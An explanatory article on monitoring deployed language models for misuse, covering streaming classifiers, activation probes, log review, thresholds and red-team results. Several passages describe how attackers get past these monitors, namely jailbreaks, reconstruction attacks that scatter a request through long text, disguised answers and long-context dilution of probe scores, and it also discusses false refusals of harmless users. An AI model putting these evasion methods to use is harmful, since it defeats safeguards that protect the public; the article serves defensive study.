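# Detecting Misuse of Deployed AI Models: Real-Time Classifiers, Activation Probes and Log Review

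## What are real-time classifiers, activation probes and log review?

Misuse monitoring means checking a deployed AI model's traffic for people using the model to do harm, such as by writing malware, running scams or flooding a shop with fake reviews. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do this in three main ways. Real-time classifiers are separate models that score requests and answers as they pass through the service. Activation probes are much smaller classifiers that take their input from inside the monitored model. Log review is the later search of stored conversations by software, people or both.

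OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists all three among its defences against cyber misuse in *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published shortly before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also uses all three, and Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models. OpenAI runs separate monitors for damage that a model does without any user asking for it.

### The path of a request

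Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" The service first builds a prompt from the question, the conversation so far, the operator's standing instructions and any files or search results the model needs. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "household" might stay whole while "cleaners" becomes "clean" and "ers".

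The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activations depend on context, so those for "mix" differ between a question about bleach and one about cake batter. The model uses the last layer's activations to produce one token of the answer, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The user usually sees the words appear as the model generates them. The service then saves the request, the answer and the conversation so far in a log, unless the customer's terms rule out storage.

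### Why companies do not rely on refusals alone

The first defence is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. However, some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), many highly effective and widely known jailbreaks work on most current models when no classifier is in place. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions in a field, because a novice would probably need weeks or months of repeated help to build a biological weapon. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also judge current refusal training too fragile to be the only protection.

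Training has improved since then. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. These tests are deliberate attempts to defeat the model, so the rate does not describe ordinary traffic, but a determined attacker would make such attempts and could repeat them. If each try were independent, twenty tries at that rate would produce at least one success about 83 percent of the time. Real tries are not independent, since some requests will fail every time, so this calculation only illustrates why persistence matters. OpenAI accounts for persistence in a harder test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a series of attacks.

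A monitor outside the model gives the attacker a second system to get past. A company can also change the monitor without retraining the main model, and Anthropic has altered its classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 to make them more robust and cheaper to run. The monitor can also be lifted for customers with a legitimate need. One large life sciences company is allowed up to 10,000 such exemptions, after manual vetting.

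Monitors use computing power and sometimes obstruct honest users, so companies tend to reserve the strictest ones for their most capable models. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic ran its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons on Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on refusal training, usage rules and channels for reporting problems for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Where each monitor looks

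The three methods differ in what they take as input and in how much they can still prevent.

| Monitor | Input | When it runs | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on requests | Text of the prompt, including files and search results | Before the answer starts | The whole answer |
| Classifier on answers | Text of the answer so far | While the model writes | The rest of the answer |
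| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers for each token | While the model processes the text | The whole answer, or the rest of it |
| Log review | Stored exchanges, from one account or many | Afterwards | Further use by the same people |

A classifier reads text and outputs a score for how likely that text is to break a stated rule. A chemical-weapons classifier might give the question about cleaners 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, with several running at once alongside the main conversation. Together they have to process trillions of tokens.

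According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, web results and attached files. A document that the user never opened could therefore get a request flagged. A classifier can stop a request before the answer begins or cut the answer off partway through.

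A probe works on activations instead of words. Kramár and colleagues take the numbers from one layer in the middle of the model and train a small program on examples of harmful and harmless prompts. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score, which might be 0.1 for the cleaner question. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra expense, whereas checking all traffic with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. The published Gemini tests covered only prompts and one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's answers to future work.

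Log review starts after an exchange is over, when it is too late to withhold the answer. Anthropic notes that offline monitors can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for a reply and the monitors can use more computation per exchange. Reviewers can also compare many exchanges. In one method, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level.

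The delay can be considerable. After detecting one espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent, and banned accounts as it identified them.

How much companies value this work seems to depend on its purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says the company has given offline monitoring a lower priority in its defences against chemical and biological weapons, where the aim was to find jailbreaks in use and the results were not "actionable enough". But Anthropic's investigators still look for misuse after the fact. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations they disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from influence campaigns to fraud.

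### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. With a threshold of 0.8, a request that scores 0.85 raises a flag and one that scores 0.04 does not. A flag is the monitor's signal that an exchange or an account looks risky, whatever the company then does about it. For example, an alert on an account that has sent fifty suspicious requests in an hour is a flag.

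Monitors make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the monitor flags, such as the question about cleaners if the chemical-weapons classifier scores it above the threshold. A false negative is a harmful exchange that the monitor lets through, such as a request for a scam email that scores 0.3.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. If 10 exchanges in 10,000 are harmful, the base rate is 0.1 percent. Suppose a monitor flags 8 of those 10, along with 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 20 percent and its false positive rate is about 0.5 percent, but it raises about six false flags for every true one.

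Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but raises more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both missed misuse and false alarms unless the monitor separates misuse from other traffic perfectly. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic.

These alarms affect real users. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, one person claimed that OpenAI had banned his account after he used its coding tool, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions. The claim rests on his own post, but an OpenAI engineer replied that nobody should lose an account just for taking devices apart in this way. The engineer said the blocks were largely accidental and a fix was under way.

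### What can follow a flag

A flag is a suspicion, and companies respond to it in steps. A help page from OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. The possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe, are these:

- The service steers the answer. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt that make Claude respond differently.
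- The answer waits for a second automated check. In Codex, the response either resumes after the check or gives way to a notice that the content "can't be shown". Users can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model to which OpenAI does not apply this check.
- A weaker model takes over. Anthropic re-runs flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 on the older Opus 4.8 and shows the user a notice. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, as it explains in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, with the older GPT-5.2 as the substitute. An honest user still gets an answer, and a malicious one gets less help.
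- The service blocks the request outright. Anthropic does this, with no substitute model, when someone tries to extract Claude's internal reasoning.
- The whole account comes under closer watch. After a run of risky-looking requests, OpenAI may apply its extra check to everything the account sends for a while, whatever the subject. For accounts that it rates as higher risk, OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests.
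- People investigate. At Anthropic, investigators review the activity to learn what the person was doing and by what methods, and try to establish who was behind it where the evidence allows.
- The company warns the user, suspends the account or closes it. OpenAI treats a warning as separate from a suspension, though continued violations can lead to permanent closure. Penalties can be steeper for some offences: Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that a flag for sexual content involving children brings a 24-hour pause from ChatGPT, and that repeated violations can lead to a report to the police.

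Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. Its reasons for banning an account include violations of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries, so the total is not a count of dangerous people. By comparison, a later Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year, some found by automated safeguards and others by human investigators.

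### Subtle misuse

Some misuse, such as a demand for working ransomware, is easy to recognise from a single request. Subtle misuse is activity that looks like legitimate work, or whose harm does not show in any single exchange.

Many cases of the first kind come from cybersecurity, where much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A company's own security team and an attacker may both ask a model to find the weak points in a login page. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their tests partly because harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. It is often impossible to tell from the wording whether a request is harmful, because that depends on who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system.

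A click farm, a business that sells fake clicks, likes and reviews, is an example of the second kind. Its operator asks a chatbot for a friendly three-sentence review of a phone case. A classifier and a probe both give the request a low score, which is reasonable because many honest customers want help with a review. Over the afternoon, the same account asks for four hundred more, each in the voice of a different buyer. No request is worse than the first, so a monitor that checks one exchange at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. The pattern is visible only when a person or program reviews the account's requests together. Anthropic uses its summaries to look for larger operations of this sort, such as automated influence campaigns.

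Real-time systems are starting to gain some of this wider view. The OpenAI system card for Astra describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations, which OpenAI tested on cases where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI has also given its cyber monitors more context, though it describes that change only for users it already considers high risk.

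## How does a classifier decide to stop an answer while it is being written?

A streaming classifier scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and the service cuts the answer off once a score passes the threshold. Users see the answer as it is written, so if the service checked only the finished answer, they might already have read the harmful part. Holding the answer back until that check was over would make every honest user wait.

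The classifier has to score incomplete text. *FreoStream* (2026) formally describes a classifier that receives the user's prompt, the tokens written so far and the newest token, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". A single "unsafe" ends the answer. The classifier has to decide without the later tokens, which sometimes matter most. For example, an answer that opens with "Some cleaning products react with each other" could continue as a warning or as instructions for mixing them.

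*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer.

### A written policy

Sharma and colleagues begin with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they call a constitution. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about how Claude should behave.) In the chemical-weapons version, the rules cover restricted content, including how to acquire, purify or mass-produce controlled chemicals, and permitted content, including the uses of common medicines, the chemistry of baking and the safe handling of household products.

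The permitted list also contains requests that are harmful in other ways, such as one for a phishing scam. A chemical-weapons classifier should let that request through and leave it to other safeguards. Some entries reuse words from the restricted list with harmless meanings, such as "increasing concentration when working" and "purification of natural gas". These presumably keep the classifier from learning to flag words regardless of their meaning.

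The permitted list improves security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without it resisted attacks less well, probably because they give high scores to a larger share of harmless text. The company would then have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking honest users, which would let more attacks through.

### From rules to training examples

A classifier learns from examples, and few real conversations about chemical weapons exist to learn from. Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples instead:

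1. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests that span the categories in the constitution. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that crept in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the operator's instructions and adding known styles of jailbreak.
4. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including attacks that run over several turns.
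5. The team adds harmless conversations, which it collected from contractors and not from Claude's users.

This method produces many labelled examples without anyone having to sort them by hand. Sharma and colleagues warn that stray refusals and weak attacks in the training data can make the classifier worse, so they recommend checking that each generated jailbreak works on an unprotected model.

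### A score for every token

The team then fine-tuned existing Claude models on these examples, meaning they trained the models further on this one task. The prompt classifier gives a verdict on the whole prompt. The answer classifier has a small extra component that turns the model's internal numbers at each token into a score between 0 and 1. This score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given the part written so far.

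Training adjusts the classifier to make a total penalty as small as possible:

L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the score after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty if the answer is harmful and about 2.3 if it is harmless. The sum runs over every token, so the classifier has to score the answer accurately throughout, not only at the end. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. It acts as a stabiliser, and λ sets its weight.

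Sharma and colleagues changed one thing to match how the service uses the scores. Suppose the scores for an answer run 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6. The service stops at the second token, so the later drop to 0.4 comes too late to help. In effect, the highest score so far decides the outcome. The team therefore trained the classifier on a mixture of the current score s_t and the running maximum:

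p_t = (1 − w) · s_t + w · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight w starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because at each step the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of labelling whole answers. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, the standard penalty pulls the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. The score then reflects both what the text contains and a guess about what will follow.

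### Forecasts, sentences and shortcuts

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a system that predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are and can stop the answer before any violation appears. The paper reports that this system stops more answers on time and misses fewer harmful ones than a comparable system that waits for harm to begin. Its training data also takes less work to produce, because nobody has to mark the exact word where harm begins. However, a system that acts on predictions may cut off an answer that was heading for a safety warning.

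*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its training data marks the point at which each unsafe answer becomes harmful, and the classifier learns from every token after it. This addresses a flaw in typical datasets, where nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. In use, such a classifier would cut off a careful reply to an alarming question and could miss a reply that starts out harmless and becomes harmful. To counter this, the developers added 106,043 corrective examples to an initial set of 478,532. The same flaw could inflate other streaming classifiers' test scores, so a high score means little unless the test includes answers that change partway through.

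Developers also have to choose how much text to score at a time. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, checks the prompt and then labels every token of the answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. However, a single token carries little meaning, and *SentGuard* (2026) attributes unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms to token-by-token checks. SentGuard instead checks each complete sentence and shows it to the user only after it passes, so the text arrives in larger pieces.

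### Setting the threshold and stopping in time

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their two classifiers as a pair. They first set limits on false positives, using WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring needless refusals. For example, the classifiers could raise the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. They then picked the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting all the limits.

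A classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it too late, after the user has already seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 answers that the model had given to jailbreak attempts. The classifiers blocked 96.7 percent of the attempts. For each one that the answer classifier had blocked, the researchers cut off the answer at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. They then asked a language model whether the text the user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of all attempts. These cases are in addition to the 3.3 percent of attempts that the classifiers did not block.

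The software around the classifier also has to work. During one attack on an early version, the classifier correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let the service send up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph of text. The attack seemed to have defeated the classifier completely until the team found the error. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that a bug in the surrounding system can serve as a jailbreak.

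### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known results come from different ones.

The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team invited 405 people to red-team it, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that drew out answers to ten forbidden questions. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is the low end of that range.

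None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

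The team then built a practical version for chemical weapons only. They lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

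The practical version had a tolerable refusal rate, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks had tested the prototype. The team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject and replayed a sample of the old attacks. Fewer succeeded than against the prototype, and the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74 percent. However, the attackers had not designed those attacks for the new system, so the replay was an easier test than a fresh exercise would have been. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

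Partial protection could still make long projects much harder to complete. Purely as an illustration, Sharma and colleagues modelled a 50-step process in which an attacker gets full detail on 60 percent of the steps and about half the detail on the rest. Under their assumptions, the chance of completing the whole process falls by a factor of about 100,000. The real reduction would probably be much smaller, because the model treats each step as independent and doesn't allow the attacker to retry.

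### Why an answer needs its prompt

The answer classifier in the first version did not receive the prompt. Suppose someone lists four cleaning products and asks which two produce a poisonous gas when mixed, and the model replies, "The second and the fourth." Without the question, nobody could tell what this answer is about or whether it is dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and trained the prompt classifier to block requests for coded answers, to protect the answer classifier. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past this arrangement. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the prompt classifier misses it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, and the answer classifier misses the harmful content.

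Attacks that use disguise often make the model's answers worse. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one such attack and 32.3 percent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that worsen the answers less.

An exchange classifier scores an answer together with its prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking into account the prompt and the earlier text. Reconstruction attacks, which split a harmful request into pieces, often become visible at this stage because the model has to put the pieces together to answer.

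The team made the exchange classifier by giving its existing prompt classifier the answer as well as the prompt, with no special training. Rereading the prompt for every batch would take a lot of computation, since prompts in a 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers only about 600. The system therefore saves its work on the prompt and processes only the new tokens.

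### How much the exchange classifier helped

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. They gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against key points from an unprotected model's answers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the unprotected model's score.

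| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under protection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
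| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities by more than half without refusing more requests. The team had set both it and the earlier system to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, and the exchange classifier refused fewer requests in its first week of real use. It cost about 50 percent more to run because it read answers with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the earlier system had used a smaller one.

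The counts are too small to show on their own that the exchange classifier is more robust. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if both systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities turned up at random, it would have two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. The systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much. Later evidence also suggests that scoring answers in context helps. Another system that did so, but used less compute, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. The design also has a strong rationale, because a classifier that reads only the answer cannot recognise harm that depends on the question.

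### Training a classifier or prompting a general model

Instead of training a classifier, a company could give a general-purpose model the written policy and an exchange, and ask whether the exchange breaks the rules. Sharma and colleagues tested prompted classifiers of this kind early on, and later compared three versions, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with their trained ones. One received only instructions, another reasoned step by step before deciding, and the third also had 32 examples to follow.

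The trained classifiers blocked the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least. Part of the saving came from using the smaller Haiku model, which training made capable enough for the task. Larger classifiers, more training data and more varied examples improved robustness further. The comparison is limited because Anthropic built both the classifiers and the test, and because today's general models may apply a written policy better than the 2024 model did.

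The two approaches differ most when the policy changes. With a prompted model, the company edits the instructions, and the new rule can apply to the next request. With a trained classifier, the company has to edit the constitution, generate new examples, retrain the classifier and reset the threshold, and the old rule still applies until it finishes. The written constitution shortens this work because nobody has to collect and label conversations by hand, and Sharma and colleagues used it to fix weaknesses they found during development. With either approach, the company should repeat its tests, because a small change in wording can alter the scores of exchanges unrelated to the new rule.

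Prompted models therefore suit rules that change often or checks that run on little traffic. Trained classifiers suit stable rules and heavy traffic, where attackers are persistent and small savings on each exchange add up.

### What companies run in 2026

Anthropic still bases its protections against chemical and biological weapons on Constitutional Classifiers. The production design that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 runs an activation probe before the exchange classifier to save money. Anthropic generally runs a bug bounty on a new version of its classifiers before making a significant change. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

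Anthropic has since extended these classifiers to smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without them, but by October 2026 its successor, Haiku 5.5, had them, as did Claude Sonnet 5.5. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have broader restrictions, which also limit some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

OpenAI's 2025 system cards, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describe a first stage that filters by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and only biology conversations go to a second check that takes more compute. A topic is easier to detect than a jailbreak, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second check.

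According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and vetted customers can use Mythos with looser restrictions. Anthropic gave Fable's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and accepts that they will block some harmless work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also relaxed one rule, so any Fable 5.1 user can now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

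## How does a probe read risk from a model's internal activity?

An activation probe estimates risk from a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed.

According to Kramár and colleagues, probes began as a research tool for finding what information each layer of a model carries. If a simple formula can tell French from Spanish using only the activations at layer 10, layer 10 must carry information about language. Misuse monitoring uses the same kind of formula, trained on examples labeled for harm instead of language.

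### A weighted sum

The simplest design, a linear probe, scores one token in two steps:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a₁ to a_d are the token's activations (usually several thousand), w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a fixed offset. The raw score, z, can be any number. The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

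Suppose a token had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1.5, −0.5 and 2. The products are 3, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5. With an offset of −3, the raw score is 1.5 and the final score is about 0.82.

Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights and leaves the main model unchanged. The developer runs harmful and harmless prompts through the main model, records the activations and gives the probe arbitrary starting weights. Training compares each score p with the correct label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and changes each weight in proportion to (y − p) times the matching activation. If a harmful example scores only 0.3, the weights on its positive activations go up and those on its negative activations go down, so the same example would score higher next time. Kramár and colleagues repeated this kind of adjustment 1,000 times on a set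 of 3,175 examples.

The probe's weights define a single direction in the space of possible activations. Only movement along that direction changes the score (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Two prompts can produce very different activations and still get the same score if the differences are all in directions that don't affect it.

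### Why a probe costs so little

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. A linear probe that uses every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

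A separate classifier has to run its own full calculation, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For the small Gemma 3 4B, that is about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

These estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that their precision hardly matters. Kramár and colleagues report that even their best probes, which include a small neural network, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models used for comparison.

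*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study also led by Hoagy Cunningham, examined how much accuracy is lost in exchange for this saving. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their better probes outperformed a classifier that used 2 percent as much computation as the main model, but did worse than one that used 9 percent. They estimated that the least computationally demanding of their good probes used 0.1 percent, though this figure is only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

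As a compromise, they also copied the main model's final layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25 percent as much compute as the main model, but in an illustrative calculation it needed only 4.25 percent.

### One label for a whole exchange

Probes that monitor an answer as the model writes it have the same training problem as streaming classifiers. When the whole exchange has only one label, the usual training penalty leads to misleading scores for harmless openings.

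Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training to deal with this. One is smoothing. Instead of judging each token on its own raw score, they take the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

A single odd token then has little effect. If one token has a raw score of 6 and its neighbours all score 0, the average never rises above 0.375, whereas a passage that scores 6 throughout brings the average up to 6.

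The other change is a weighted penalty, which concentrates training on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ v_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where v_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is the penalty from the previous section, σ is the sigmoid function, and v_t is the share of the total weight that position t receives. The setting τ controls how concentrated the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large τ spreads it almost evenly across all positions. The team used τ = 1.

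Suppose a harmful answer begins with 100 harmless positions that each have a smoothed score of −3, followed by 20 harmful positions that each have a score of 3. If every position counted equally, the opening would carry 83 percent of the weight and the average penalty would be about 2.5. The weighted penalty gives each opening position about 1/400 of the weight of each harmful one, so the opening carries about 1 percent of the total weight and the penalty falls below 0.1. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with little penalty.

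The same rule penalizes false alarms in a harmless answer. If a few positions score 3 and the rest score −3, the high scores get most of the weight, though all of them are wrong. This matches how the service uses the probe, since a single high score can stop an answer or send it for a further check.

In the team's tests, a probe trained with neither change let the most attacks through, either change alone helped, and the two together worked best. The combination also beat the running-maximum method that Anthropic had used for its first answer classifier. A window of about 16 tokens worked best among the lengths the team tried. Longer windows did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages.

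### A running average while the answer streams

Once the probe is in use, a 16-token window means storing the last 16 scores for every conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a running average, which needs only one stored number. Each new average is a mixture of the latest score and the previous average. With a factor of 0.5, the value that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found best in early experiments, the rule is:

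average_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × average_(t−1)

Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and the average starts at 0. The table compares one isolated high score with a run of moderately high ones.

| Token | Isolated score | Running average | Sustained scores | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.375 | 4 | 3.75 |

The isolated score of 6 brings the average up to 3, which is below the threshold, and the average then falls away. The four scores of 4 bring it to 3.75, so the monitor raises a flag at the fourth token. (At the third, the average only equals the threshold.)

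Averaging gives only limited protection against isolated high scores, because the latest token contributes half of each new average. In this example, a single score above 7 would raise a flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided such extremes by averaging the scores after the sigmoid step, so one token could add at most 0.5.

### Pooling the scores of a long input

To screen a prompt, a monitor has to combine the scores of all the prompt's tokens into one decision. Developers call this pooling, and the obvious method is to take the mean.

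The mean works badly when a short harmful passage sits inside a long harmless text. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and ten in a row have a raw score of 5 while the rest have a score of −1. The mean is −0.994. Without the harmful passage it would be −1, so no practical threshold could separate the two cases. If the monitor instead averages every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, the harmful prompt scores 5 and the harmless one −1.

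This second method works only if the high-scoring tokens are close together. If the ten in this example were far apart, no ten-token window would contain more than one of them, and the highest average would be only −0.4.

An attention probe tries to solve the problem by learning which tokens matter. It computes a weighted mean, with the weights also coming from the activations:

score = Σ e^(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

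Here y_j is the list of numbers a small neural network produces from token j's activations. The probe uses the learned list v to compute the token's score and the learned list q to compute its weight. Probes often use several pairs of v and q, called heads, and add their results.

Attention probes can also score an answer as the model writes it. For each head, the probe stores the numerator and denominator of the fraction as running totals, and each new token adds one term to each total. The probe doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens, so the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

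However, even a large difference in weight can be too small for a very long input. Suppose each harmful token in the earlier example gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 10,000-token prompt, the ten harmful tokens have about half the total weight, and the pooled score is about 2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same ten tokens have about 1 percent of the weight, and the pooled score falls to −0.93.

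Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but makes a misleading result more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million has a misleadingly high score and such tokens turn up at random, a short prompt will rarely contain one, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain at least one about 59 percent of the time.

### What happened with long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems when they tested probes for cyber misuse on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the dangerous request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The team left out 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data.

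Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The team selected a windowed attention probe, which computes weighted means within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest mean. The table compares it with other probes and with two general language models given written instructions for spotting cyber misuse.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
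| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring token per head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |
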